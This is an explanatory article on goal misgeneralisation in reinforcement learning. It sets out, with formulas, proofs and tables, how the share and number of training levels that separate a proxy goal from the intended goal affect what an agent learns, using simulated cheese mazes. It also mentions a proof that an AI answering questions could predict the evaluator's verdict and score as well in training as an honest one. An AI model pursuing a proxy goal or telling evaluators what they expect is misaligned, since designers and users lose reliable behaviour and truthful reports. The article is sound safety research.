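# How much disambiguating training data an agent needs to learn the intended goal

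## Ambiguous levels, proxy goals and the question of proportion

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward, which the designer chooses to express a goal. But the agent learns only from the situations it meets in training, and in most of those, pursuing some other goal may earn exactly as much reward. To disambiguate the two goals, the training data must include situations where they require different behaviour. How much of this data an agent needs to learn the intended goal is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. Most of the experiments so far use simple games and mazes.

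Suppose a simulated mouse earns one point for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze, and in nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. In those mazes, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner and ignore the cheese scores as well as one that has learned to go to the cheese. Only the rare mazes with cheese elsewhere distinguish the two, and if they are rare enough, the corner-seeking mouse loses almost no reward in training. When later mazes have cheese in random places, it will still run efficiently to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in this environment and formally defined the problem it illustrates in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

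### Levels, policies, return and regret

A level is one concrete situation, in this case a single maze with its walls, cheese and the mouse's starting square. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, and the reward is the number the agent receives at each step. Return is the total reward over an episode (one attempt at a level), with later reward counting for less. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return any policy could get.

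In symbols, write θ for a level and π for a policy, which gives a probability for each action in each state s of the level. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the expected return of π in θ is

V(π; θ) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

and its regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

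A mouse that reaches the cheese in d steps therefore earns γᵈ⁻¹, which is larger for shorter routes. Both quantities extend to a distribution of levels, Λ, by averaging. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can see which level it is in, so one policy can be the best in every level and zero regret is always possible. An agent that cannot see the whole level may be unable to avoid some regret.

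The reward R expresses the intended goal, "go to the cheese". The proxy goal, "go to the corner", has its own reward function, which the designer never uses in training. Ṽ denotes the return a policy would earn under this function.

### Wrong goal, missing skill, wrong reward

The corner-seeking mouse is a case of goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. The paper defines goal misgeneralisation as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as if to maximise a different reward. Saying that an agent "pursues" a goal here describes its behaviour, and the network need not represent the goal, let alone desire it.

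In a capability failure, by contrast, a mouse might memorise one route and then bump into walls when its starting square moves. To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compared how likely an agent's path would be under a goal-seeking policy with how likely it would be under an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, the same as a policy that had generalised correctly. For a policy that got stuck, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so researchers mostly check how well the agent does on a plausible proxy instead.

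*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must also be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do so. One agent in the paper had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and accumulated negative reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck hurt its score less, since an agent that does nothing in that world usually scores zero or one.

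The reward is written correctly in all of these cases. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent scores badly on the same reward that trained it, whereas an agent trained on a wrong reward scores well on it but produces a result the designer dislikes. The mouse in the empty corner is an example of goal misgeneralisation because the training reward would give it nothing there.

Langosco and colleagues don't specify how low "low reward" has to be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set an explicit threshold using regret. But regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best achievable outcome, not how much harm it does, so the mouse in the corner has the same regret as a mouse that never moves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to theoretical work that measures everything against the best achievable outcome, since an agent can fall well short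 of it and still do some good.

### Classifying a level

An ambiguous level is one where every best policy for the proxy goal is also a best policy for the intended goal:

argmax Ṽ(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V(π; θ).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "non-distinguishing". A level is C-distinguishing, for a constant C of zero or more, if some policy is best for the proxy goal and yet falls more than C short on the intended one:

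there is a π that maximises Ṽ(π; θ) and has G(π; θ) > C.

Two mazes show how this works. Both are open three-by-three grids in which the mouse starts at the bottom right and γ is 0.9.

In the first maze the cheese lies in the top-left corner, four steps away. Six routes of that length reach it, and each earns 0.9³, or 0.729, whether the goal is the cheese or the corner. The two goals have the same best policies, so the level is ambiguous. No amount of training in it would teach a corner-seeking mouse to seek the cheese instead.

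In the second maze the cheese is at the top right, two steps straight up, and the best return is 0.9. One of the six shortest routes to the top-left corner runs through the cheese. Eating the cheese ends the episode before the mouse reaches the corner, so an optimal policy for the corner goal takes one of the other five. Once the mouse has reached the corner, its later moves don't affect its return on the corner goal. If it stays there, it earns nothing from the cheese and its regret is 0.9, but if it goes on to the cheese, it arrives after six steps, earns 0.59 and has a regret of 0.31. The level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.9, because the definition requires only that some corner-optimal policy has a regret that high. This is why the paper's full term is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

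Walls can change whether a level is ambiguous or distinguishing, even if the cheese stays in the same place. If walls seal off the top-right square in the second maze, every policy earns zero from the cheese. All policies, including those that seek the corner, are then equally good for the intended goal, so the level is ambiguous. If walls seal off the top-left corner instead, all policies are equally good for the proxy goal. Some of them avoid the cheese, so the level is distinguishing.

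Every level falls into one class or the other when C is zero, but with a larger C some levels belong to neither. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the cheese is eight steps away, the best possible return is 0.48, so no policy can fall 0.5 short of that. This matters less in the experiments, which set γ to 0.999 and stop an episode after 128 steps, so even the most distant reachable cheese is worth about 0.88.

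The experiments also use shortcuts to classify levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count a maze as distinguishing whenever the cheese is not in the corner. Their mazes measure 13 by 13, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. In about 7% of the mazes with randomly placed cheese, the mouse cannot reach it, so a nominal share of 10% distinguishing levels is nearer 9.3%. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use a version with no inner walls and 121 open squares, where levels are misclassified only when randomly placed cheese lands in the corner, one time in 121. In a third kind of task, a mouse collects keys to open chests. Levels with three keys and ten chests count as ambiguous and levels with ten keys and three chests as distinguishing, but these classes are approximate because the distinction also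 depends on the exact layout.

### Why the two goals play unequal parts

A level is ambiguous if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. The reverse need not hold, because the condition only concerns whether training in the level ever penalises pursuing the proxy. In the maze with the sealed-off cheese, any policy is best for the cheese goal, but only going to the corner is best for the corner goal. The maze is still ambiguous, because no reward in it could turn the mouse away from the corner.

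*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of best policies throughout training. By this symmetric definition the sealed-off maze is not ambiguous, so the definition is a poor tool for counting useful training levels. It is enough for the paper's proof that a training method favouring no fully capable agent over another may produce one that misgeneralises. The one-way condition would also be enough for that proof, since an agent that is perfect for the proxy in training would then be perfect for the intended goal too, and training would not rule it out.

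Whether a level is distinguishing also depends on the proxy. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. If the cross is the only object in the maze, then "reach the red thing", "reach the cross-shaped thing" and "reach any object" all fit the reward. Adding a red ring that earns no reward distinguishes the intended goal from "reach the red thing" but not from "reach the cross-shaped thing". Adding a blue cross instead does the reverse. The same training set can therefore contain many distinguishing levels for one proxy and none for another, so the claim that 10% of levels are distinguishing is incomplete unless the proxy is specified.

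Designers seldom know in advance which proxy goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

### From training to deployment

Goal misgeneralisation does its damage when ambiguous levels dominate in training and distinguishing levels dominate in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift and describe it with three numbers and two distributions. The training distribution puts probability α on C-distinguishing levels and the rest on ambiguous ones. The deployment distribution does the same with probability β, where

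0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1.

Both distributions leave out levels that belong to neither class, which is a simplification. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one. An agent that follows the proxy in the harmful way loses more than C in each distinguishing level and nothing in the ambiguous ones, so it loses more than βC on average at deployment. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the average loss is more than 0.45, while the best possible return is at most 1.

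In the experiments the training distribution is a mixture of two level generators, one for each class:

Λ(α) = (1 − α) Λ(ambiguous) + α Λ(distinguishing).

The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the trained agents only on levels from the distinguishing generator, so β was roughly one.

This set-up assumes that the agent can train on distinguishing levels, for instance because a simulator can produce them, though nobody has to know beforehand which levels these are. It also assumes that the reward in those levels is correct, so that a mouse that finds the cheese in an odd place is rewarded. The second assumption is more demanding, since designers are most likely to have got the reward wrong in unusual situations that they never considered. If either assumption fails, a larger α may not help.

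### Share, number and variety

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when some of its training experience distinguishes that goal from the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields gave protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. Apples earned reward and shields never did, so training contained the information needed to tell "collect apples" from "collect shields". In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. The amount of disambiguating experience made the difference, but "amount" can refer to several things.

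The amount of disambiguating data can mean the share α of distinguishing levels in training, which determines how many appear on average in each batch the agent learns from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated their agents on batches of 256 levels. A batch contains two or three distinguishing levels on average when α is 1%, but about three in four batches contain none when α is 0.1%.

The amount of disambiguating data can also mean the absolute number of distinguishing levels the agent meets, which depends on how long training lasts. A standard run of 200 million steps covers about 1.56 million levels. If the share of distinguishing levels, α, is 10%, the agent meets about 156,000 of them. It meets about 1,560 at 0.1% and 16 at 0.001%. Under domain randomisation, the standard method of drawing levels from a fixed distribution, longer training raises this number without changing the share.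 Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested longer training in a maze where the proxy goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese. At 0.1%, the agent still misgeneralised after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps brought only limited gains.

It is unclear whether longer training can make up for a low share of distinguishing levels. At an α of 0.01%, 1,500 million steps include about 1,200 of these levels, fewer than the 0.1% agent had met while it was still failing. Either the small number of distinguishing levels or their small share could explain the result at 0.01%.

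Variety is a matter of how the distinguishing levels differ among themselves, and a high share can go with very little of it. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper-right corner of their maze and enlarged the region step by step. With a region of three by three squares, roughly eight levels in nine have the cheese outside the exact corner, so nearly all of training counts against the proxy "go to the corner square". The agents nevertheless went on using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A looser proxy, "go to the upper-right area", still earned most of the reward. (In CoinRun, a platform game where a coin normally sits at the far right, the same researchers found that placing it at random in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and there the random positions were not confined to one area.)

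An average can also hide poor coverage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each trained agent on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents did well with the cheese in most positions but failed with it in a few. Such an agent has a good mean return on distinguishing levels, and only testing each position separately reveals its failures.

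## Why imperfect training can ignore a small share of levels

Real training only gets close to the highest possible average return, and a policy can get close while failing in every distinguishing level if those levels are rare enough. If training always reached the highest return, the share of distinguishing levels, α, would hardly matter. For any α above zero, the resulting policy would have no regret in any distinguishing level that can occur in training.

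### Exact optimisation

The ideal case depends on an identity that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for any distribution of levels Λ:

G(π; Λ) = max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ).

The left side is the policy's average regret, which compares it in each level with the best policy for that level. The right side is the gap between its average return and the best average return that any single policy can achieve. The two are equal because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy, π*, can act in every level as the best policy for that level would. No policy gets a higher return than π* in any level, so π* also has the best average return.

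A policy that exactly maximises training return therefore has an average regret of zero. Since regret is never negative, its regret must be zero in every level that has a positive probability.

The guarantee does not cover levels that never occur in training. When α is zero, the corner-seeking mouse is an exact maximiser, and more accurate training would not change it. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compares five policies that behaved identically in a training environment with five jobs to complete. With six to ten jobs, their chances of completing them all differed. Friedl and colleagues prove that, among AI systems that answer questions, one that predicts the evaluator's verdict would score as well in training as one that reports its beliefs honestly, even if all the feedback is correct.

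### Approximate optimisation

There are several reasons why training falls short of the maximum. In the maze experiments, it ran for a fixed number of steps, each update used a limited sample of levels, and the update rule included a small bonus for random behaviour, so it did not maximise return alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent all such shortfalls with a single threshold, ε. They assume that training may produce any policy whose average training return is within ε of the best:

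V(π; train) ≥ max V(π′; train) − ε.

With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their Theorem 1 is as follows. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy within ε of the best training return that earns the highest possible proxy return at deployment and falls more than βC short of the best deployment return on the intended goal. (β is the share of distinguishing levels at deployment, and C is the regret that defines a C-distinguishing level.)

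The proof builds such a policy, π, level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, π follows a policy that is best for the proxy goal and has regret above C on the intended goal. The definition of a C-distinguishing level guarantees that such a policy exists. In every other level, π follows any policy that is best for the proxy goal. Because π is best for the proxy goal in every level, it earns the highest possible proxy return at deployment.

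The next step is to show that training could produce π. Let D be the distribution of distinguishing levels in training and A the distribution of ambiguous ones. The average training return splits into two parts:

V(π; train) = α V(π; D) + (1 − α) V(π; A).

Following the proxy costs nothing in an ambiguous level, so π does as well there as π*, the policy that is best for the intended goal everywhere:

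V(π; train) = α V(π; D) + (1 − α) V(π*; A).

Returns are never negative, so dropping the first term cannot raise the total:

V(π; train) ≥ (1 − α) V(π*; A).

The right side is the whole training return of π* minus the part it earns in distinguishing levels:

V(π; train) ≥ V(π*; train) − α V(π*; D).

No return is above 1, so the last term is at most α, which is at most ε:

V(π; train) ≥ V(π*; train) − ε.

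This puts π within the threshold. For deployment, let D′ and A′ be the corresponding distributions. The same split applies, but now π falls more than C short in each distinguishing level:

V(π; deploy) < β [V(π*; D′) − C] + (1 − β) V(π*; A′) = V(π*; deploy) − βC.

The proof works because a total failure in a fraction α of cases can lower an average by at most α. Nothing in it is specific to mazes or neural networks. It also covers the exact case, where ε is zero and the condition α ≤ ε holds only when α is zero.

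### The cost of following the proxy

It would be a mistake to read the theorem as saying that any α above ε is safe. The proof makes two worst-case assumptions, that the proxy policy earns nothing in distinguishing levels and that the best policy earns 1. Many proxy policies lose less than that. Let L be a proxy policy's average regret in the distinguishing training levels. It has no regret in the ambiguous ones, so its average training regret is exactly αL, and it stays within the threshold whenever

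αL ≤ ε.

The theorem's condition is the special case where L is 1.

The three-by-three maze with cheese at the top right shows how much L can matter. With γ at 0.9, a corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0.9 if it stays in the corner and 0.31 if it goes on to the cheese. If every distinguishing level were like this maze and ε were 0.02, a mouse that stays in the corner would be within the threshold for any α up to 2.2%, and one that goes on to the cheese would be within it for any α up to 6.5%.

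If γ is 0.999, as in the experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the detour through the corner reduces the return by only 0.004. A mouse that takes it would be within the threshold even if all the training levels were distinguishing. The detour would also reduce the return very little at deployment. Proxies that lose little return are therefore harder to remove but do less damage, at least as measured by the intended reward. The task with keys and chests allows a similar mistake, since a mouse that collects more keys than it needs may still open the chests, but later than it could have.

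### What a larger share guarantees

Splitting the average also gives a guarantee in the other direction. Any policy within ε of the best training return must satisfy

α G(π; D) + (1 − α) G(π; A) ≤ ε.

Neither term can be negative, so the first is at most ε by itself, and

G(π; D) ≤ ε/α.

This bound holds for every policy that training may produce under the model, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the existence of one bad policy. The calculation below applies the bound with ε = 0.02.

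| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | ε/α | Worst result the threshold permits in those levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | Total failure in all of them |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Average regret of 0.2, such as total failure in one level in five |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | Average regret of 0.04, such as total failure in one level in 25 |

At an α of 0.01, the bound is 2, which has no effect because regret cannot exceed 1. A policy that failed in every distinguishing level would lose at most 0.01 of average return, half of what the threshold allows. The bound starts to limit regret once α exceeds 0.02. Beyond that point, doubling α or halving ε halves the permitted regret.

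Since the bound is on an average, an agent can fail completely in particular levels and still meet it. Suppose that α is 0.5 in the open maze with 121 squares, and that the distinguishing levels spread the cheese evenly over the 120 squares outside the corner. Each of those positions then makes up about 0.4% of training. A mouse could ignore the cheese completely in four of them, lose less than 0.02 on average and still be within the threshold.

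A closely related argument applies to supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. *Just Train Twice* (2021) discusses training a model to minimise the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. No group making up at least a fraction α of the data can have a higher average loss than this, even if nobody knows which examples belong to the group. When losses are never negative, this worst-case average can be as high as the overall average loss divided by α, so a low overall average limits the loss of large groups much more tightly than that of small ones.

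The bound applies to training levels. It carries over to distinguishing levels at deployment only if their distribution is the same as in training. If the ambiguous levels also keep their distribution, average regret at deployment is at most εβ/α, because the shift multiplies the weight of the distinguishing levels by β/α and reduces the weight of the rest. With ε at 0.02, α at 0.1 and β at 0.9, that comes to 0.18. (In theory, minimax expected regret, an objective that concentrates on the levels where regret is largest, removes the dependence on α.)

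If the distinguishing levels at deployment are of a different kind from those in training, there may be no guarantee. Suppose that in training the cheese is always in the three-by-three block around the corner. A policy that fetches the cheese inside the block and goes to the corner otherwise has no regret in training, so even exact optimisation could produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran an experiment like this, with blocks of various sizes in training and the cheese anywhere in the maze in testing. Domain randomisation gave low returns for every block size. That fits the argument, but too small a share of distinguishing levels in training could also have caused the low returns.

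A limit on regret also doesn't determine whether the agent is worth deploying. Marklund and colleagues propose comparing an agent's performance with a "baseline value", which is the value obtained if nobody deploys the agent. In the cheese mazes this baseline is zero and no policy can fall below it. In a task where an agent can destroy something valuable, an agent with a regret of 0.2 could perform better or worse than the baseline.

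### How far the model matches real training

Theorem 1 shows only what training may produce. When α is below ε, the policies within the threshold include both the corner-seeking mouse and the mouse that always finds the cheese, and the model does not assign a probability to either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are describing a possibility and not modelling inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well.

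Real learners do have such tendencies. Brown and Young gave trained agents a choice between pairs of objects that they had not had to choose between in training. They ranked the objects using some of each agent's choices, and the ranking correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour. When the goals of two training stages shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences. We would not expect any of this if training picked arbitrarily from the policies within a threshold, and α, L and ε are not enough to predict it. Brown and Young therefore built a separate model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

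In Elliott and colleagues' theory, a bias towards simplicity can also favour a simpler policy with higher training regret over the optimal policy when data is limited. The theory replaces the fixed threshold with a trade-off between regret and complexity.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows ε in advance. To measure it after training, researchers need to know the best achievable return, which they can find in small games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a shortest-path algorithm for the cheese mazes and checked 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for the harder task. Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly because their maze has only 14,520 states. In more complex tasks, the best return is usually unknown. The bound is most useful to a designer who has a rough idea of α but cannot identify the distinguishing levels, since a designer who can identify them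 could more easily test the agent in them directly.

The threshold also changes during training. In one run by Elliott and colleagues, 60% of the levels had the cheese in a random position, yet the agent went through long plateaus where it headed for the top-left corner before it learned to go straight to the cheese. If training had stopped on one of those plateaus, the agent would still have headed for the corner despite the large share of distinguishing levels.

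Abdel Sadek and colleagues interpret their longer training runs in the same way. At an α of 0.1%, ignoring the cheese in every distinguishing level lowers average return by at most 0.001, so the threshold rules out this behavior only if training gets closer than 0.001 to the maximum return. At 0.01%, the figure is 0.0001. This is consistent with the agents' gradual recovery at 0.1% and their limited gains at lower shares. But it is a weak test of the model, because some value of ε would fit almost any outcome. Failure would imply that ε was at least αL, but success would also be compatible with the model. Each measured threshold therefore applies to a particular task, learner and length of training.

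### When the agent cannot see the level

Everything so far assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. The grid that the agent receives in the cheese mazes shows the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the assumption holds there. Without it, there may be some regret that no policy can avoid, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call irreducible regret. If I is the smallest average regret that any available policy can achieve, the identity becomes

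G(π; Λ) = max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ) + I,

where the maximum and the regret now consider only policies that the agent could follow with the information it has. The guarantee for distinguishing levels weakens from ε/α to (ε + I)/α.

Imagine a mouse that cannot see the cheese and has time to visit only one of two places. The cheese is in the corner with probability 1 − α and in the other place with probability α. Without discounting, going to the corner earns 1 − α on average and going to the other place earns α. If α is below one half, exact optimisation produces a mouse that always goes to the corner and fails in every distinguishing level. Better training would not help, because the mouse lacks the information it needs. Raising α above one half would only make it go to the other place every time.

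In many tasks an agent can get the missing information by giving up some return. Suppose the mouse can look around before it sets off, and that looking reduces its return by c. A mouse that looks first always finds the cheese and gets a return of 1 − c, while one that goes straight to the corner still gets 1 − α. Looking first gives a higher return only if α is greater than c, so a minimum share is needed even when optimisation is exact. When training may fall short of the maximum return by up to ε, going straight to the corner remains within the threshold for any α up to c + ε.

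## How many distinguishing levels outweigh a simpler wrong goal

The threshold model treats all policies within ε of the best training return alike. It does not describe how evidence from distinguishing levels builds up during training, or how much of it a learner needs when the proxy goal is simpler than the intended goal. Training must first draw some distinguishing levels, and a short calculation shows how many draws that takes.

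### The chance of meeting a distinguishing level

If each level is distinguishing with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that N levels include no distinguishing one is

(1 − α)ᴺ.

The chance that N levels include no distinguishing level falls to 5% when N is log 0.05 / log(1 − α), which is close to 3/α when α is small. A 95% chance of at least one distinguishing level takes about 300 levels at an α of 1%, 3,000 at 0.1% and 300,000 at 0.001%.

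The standard domain randomisation runs of Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 1.56 million levels, far more than these numbers. Each batch of levels was freshly generated, as the formula assumes, and the agent spent 128 steps in each level. At an α of 1%, about 15,600 levels are distinguishing, or about 14,500 without the mazes where the mouse cannot reach the cheese. Even at 0.001%, the smallest positive share they tried, the chance of meeting no distinguishing levels is about one in six million. But the first one may come as late as 300,000 levels in, about a fifth of the way through the run.

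Meeting the cheese in every possible square takes longer. The generator is equally likely to put the cheese in any of the 169 squares, so distinguishing levels with the cheese in a given square make up about α/169 of all levels. A 95% chance of covering every square takes about 1,370/α levels, which is 137,000 at an α of 1% and 1.37 million at 0.1%. The latter only just fits into the run. At 0.01%, the run contains about 156 distinguishing levels, too few to cover all 169 squares. An agent that generalises from one square to its neighbours doesn't need full coverage, but it has to generalise over wider gaps as α falls.

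A shortage of distinguishing levels therefore cannot explain why agents in the corner maze still misgeneralised at 1%, after meeting thousands of them. Part of the explanation may be that an agent can meet a level without learning from it. A mouse that runs to the empty corner and stays there never finds out that the cheese was worth a point. Elliott and colleagues trained their agents with a plain version of REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them, so an episode without reward contributes nothing to the update. Only episodes in which the mouse happens upon the cheese can make it less likely to go to the corner, and these become rarer as it goes there more consistently. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used also compares each return with a prediction, so an unexpected zero can make the corner route less likely, but it still doesn't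 show the mouse where the reward was.

### Two hypotheses and a prior

Another part of the explanation may be that the learner favours the proxy goal to begin with. Bayesian updating gives a way to calculate how much evidence it takes to overcome such a preference. A Bayesian learner starts with a weight for each hypothesis, the prior, and multiplies it by how well the hypothesis fits each new observation. For two hypotheses,

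posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a learner considers only "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", and starts with odds of a million to one on the corner because that rule is simpler. An ambiguous level fits both rules equally well, so it leaves the odds where they were. Suppose each distinguishing level favours the cheese by a factor of e, or about 2.7. After N levels, the odds on the corner are about

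10⁶ × e^(−αN)

and they are even when αN equals log 10⁶, which is 13.8. Fourteen distinguishing levels are enough to overturn a million-to-one prior. The share α only determines how long the learner waits for them: about 1,400 levels at an α of 1% and 1.4 million at 0.001%.

On this account, even the smallest share of distinguishing levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried would have been just enough for their training runs, which is far too optimistic. One weakness of the example is that the penalty for complexity is a fixed number, applied once. In a neural network, a goal corresponds to a region of parameter settings. The penalty depends on how precisely the parameters must be set, and it grows as data accumulates.

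### Complexity as required precision

If a solution has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and the regret near it is w₁² + w₂², then the settings with regret below some small t fill a disc of area πt. If regret depends on w₁ alone, they fill a strip of width 2√t, because w₂ can take any value. For small t, the strip is much larger than the disc. In general, the volume of settings with regret below t shrinks roughly like t^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. Both solutions have two parameters, but the strip is simpler because only one of them needs to be set precisely. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that simplicity in this theory means a smaller learning coefficient, not fewer parameters.

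After n observations, a Bayesian learner has taken most of the weight off settings with regret much above 1/n. The remaining region around a solution has a volume of roughly n^(−λ), whose negative logarithm is λ log n. A solution with a large λ therefore has a penalty that keeps growing with more data, though more and more slowly.

The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the mathematics behind this, singular learning theory, for models that learn to predict data. Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning, where the agent receives rewards and generates its own data.

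### From regret to a posterior

When an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers, there is no obvious likelihood to multiply by. Elliott and colleagues take one from control theory, in which probability is proportional to e^(−cost), and use regret as the cost. The likelihood of an episode under a policy is therefore e times smaller if its regret is 1 than if it has none. This is the factor of e in the example with two hypotheses.

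The agent's data also comes from earlier versions of itself. Averaging the regret of those episodes would measure the old policies and not the policy under consideration. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by reweighting each episode. Let w be the parameters of the candidate policy, τᵢ the i-th episode, g(τᵢ) its regret and wᵢ the parameters of the policy that produced it. Writing q(τ; w) for the probability that policy w produces episode τ, the estimated regret of w is

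Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [ q(τᵢ; w) / q(τᵢ; wᵢ) ] g(τᵢ).

An episode counts for more if the candidate policy would have been more likely than the old policy to produce it. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of the two policies' episode probabilities, so the calculation needs only their action probabilities. On average, Gₙ(w) equals the true regret G(w).

The generalised posterior then combines this estimate with a prior φ(w):

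p(w | data) ∝ e^(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w).

To compare two goals, we need the total posterior weight of a region U of parameter space. Elliott and colleagues work with its negative logarithm, the free energy:

Fₙ(U) = −log ∫ e^(−n Gₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, with the integral over U.

A lower free energy means more posterior weight. Their main theorem gives its approximate value for a small region around a local minimum of regret, w₀, when n is large:

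Fₙ(U) ≈ n Gₙ(w₀) + λ log n.

The first term penalizes regret and the second penalizes complexity. The first grows in proportion to n and the second only in proportion to log n, so a solution with less regret always has most of the weight once n is large enough. At smaller n, a simpler solution with more regret can have most of the weight.

### The critical sample size

Let δG be the regret of the proxy solution minus that of the intended one, and let δλ be the complexity of the intended solution minus that of the proxy. Subtracting the two free energies gives

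F(proxy) − F(intended) ≈ n δG − δλ log n.

The learner favours the proxy while this is negative. If both δG and δλ are positive, the balance tips at a critical sample size n*, where

n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

The share of distinguishing levels enters through δG. As in the threshold model, a proxy policy with an average regret of L in distinguishing levels has an average training regret of αL. The intended policy has none, so δG is αL and

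n* / log n* = δλ / (αL).

The table below applies this with δλ = 200 and L = 0.1. It is an illustration, which holds δλ fixed while α changes.

| Share of distinguishing levels (α) | Critical sample size (n*) | Distinguishing levels among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43,000 | 21,000 |
| 0.05 | 530,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.005 | 6.3 million | 31,000 |

Cutting α from 0.5 to 0.005 multiplies the critical sample size by almost 150. But the number of distinguishing levels needed rises by only about half. Rearranging the formula shows why:

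α n* = (δλ / L) log n*.

The left side is the number of distinguishing levels, and the total amount of data affects it only through a logarithm. According to this theory, the number of distinguishing levels therefore matters more than their share of the data, and a small share mainly delays learning the intended goal. In the threshold model, by contrast, the share determines which goal the agent learns for any fixed ε, and longer training helps only by lowering ε.

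The two models are easy to connect. The Bayesian learner favours the proxy as long as

αL < δλ (log n) / n,

which is the condition αL ≤ ε from the threshold model, except that the right side now has a definite value and shrinks with more data. After the 1.56 million levels of a standard run, a δλ of 200 gives a threshold of 0.0018. With L at 0.1, the smallest sufficient share is then 1.8%. A run twice as long would lower it to just under 1%.

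Unlike in the example with two hypotheses, ambiguous levels affect the preference between goals here. If α is zero, δG is also zero, and the proxy's free energy is lower than the intended solution's by δλ log n. This gap grows with n, so more ambiguous data strengthens the preference for the simpler goal. With a small positive α, the preference first grows and then shrinks. In the last row of the table, the proxy's advantage is greatest after 400,000 levels and disappears only after 6.3 million. An experimenter who stopped early could conclude that more training strengthens the preference for the proxy.

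This analysis assumes that the proxy is the simpler solution. If the intended goal has the smaller learning coefficient, δλ is negative and the proxy never has the advantage, however small α is.

### Stages of learning in an open maze

Elliott and colleagues tested a qualitative prediction of the theory, that training moves in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. They trained agents in their open maze of 11 by 11 squares, with α at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the discount factor γ at 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. They used 14 or 15 random seeds for each of the twelve combinations. Each update used 9,600 episodes of up to 64 steps, and a full run had 8,138 updates.

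The agents started with random moves, then typically went through up to three stages. Elliott and colleagues estimated the complexity of each stage in 25 runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

| Stage | Behaviour | Mean complexity estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, collecting the cheese if it lies up and to the left | 126 | 47 |
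| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret stayed roughly constant within each stage and fell sharply between stages, as the complexity estimate jumped. The estimates for the last two stages differ by about 200, so the δλ in the illustration above is a realistic size for this network.

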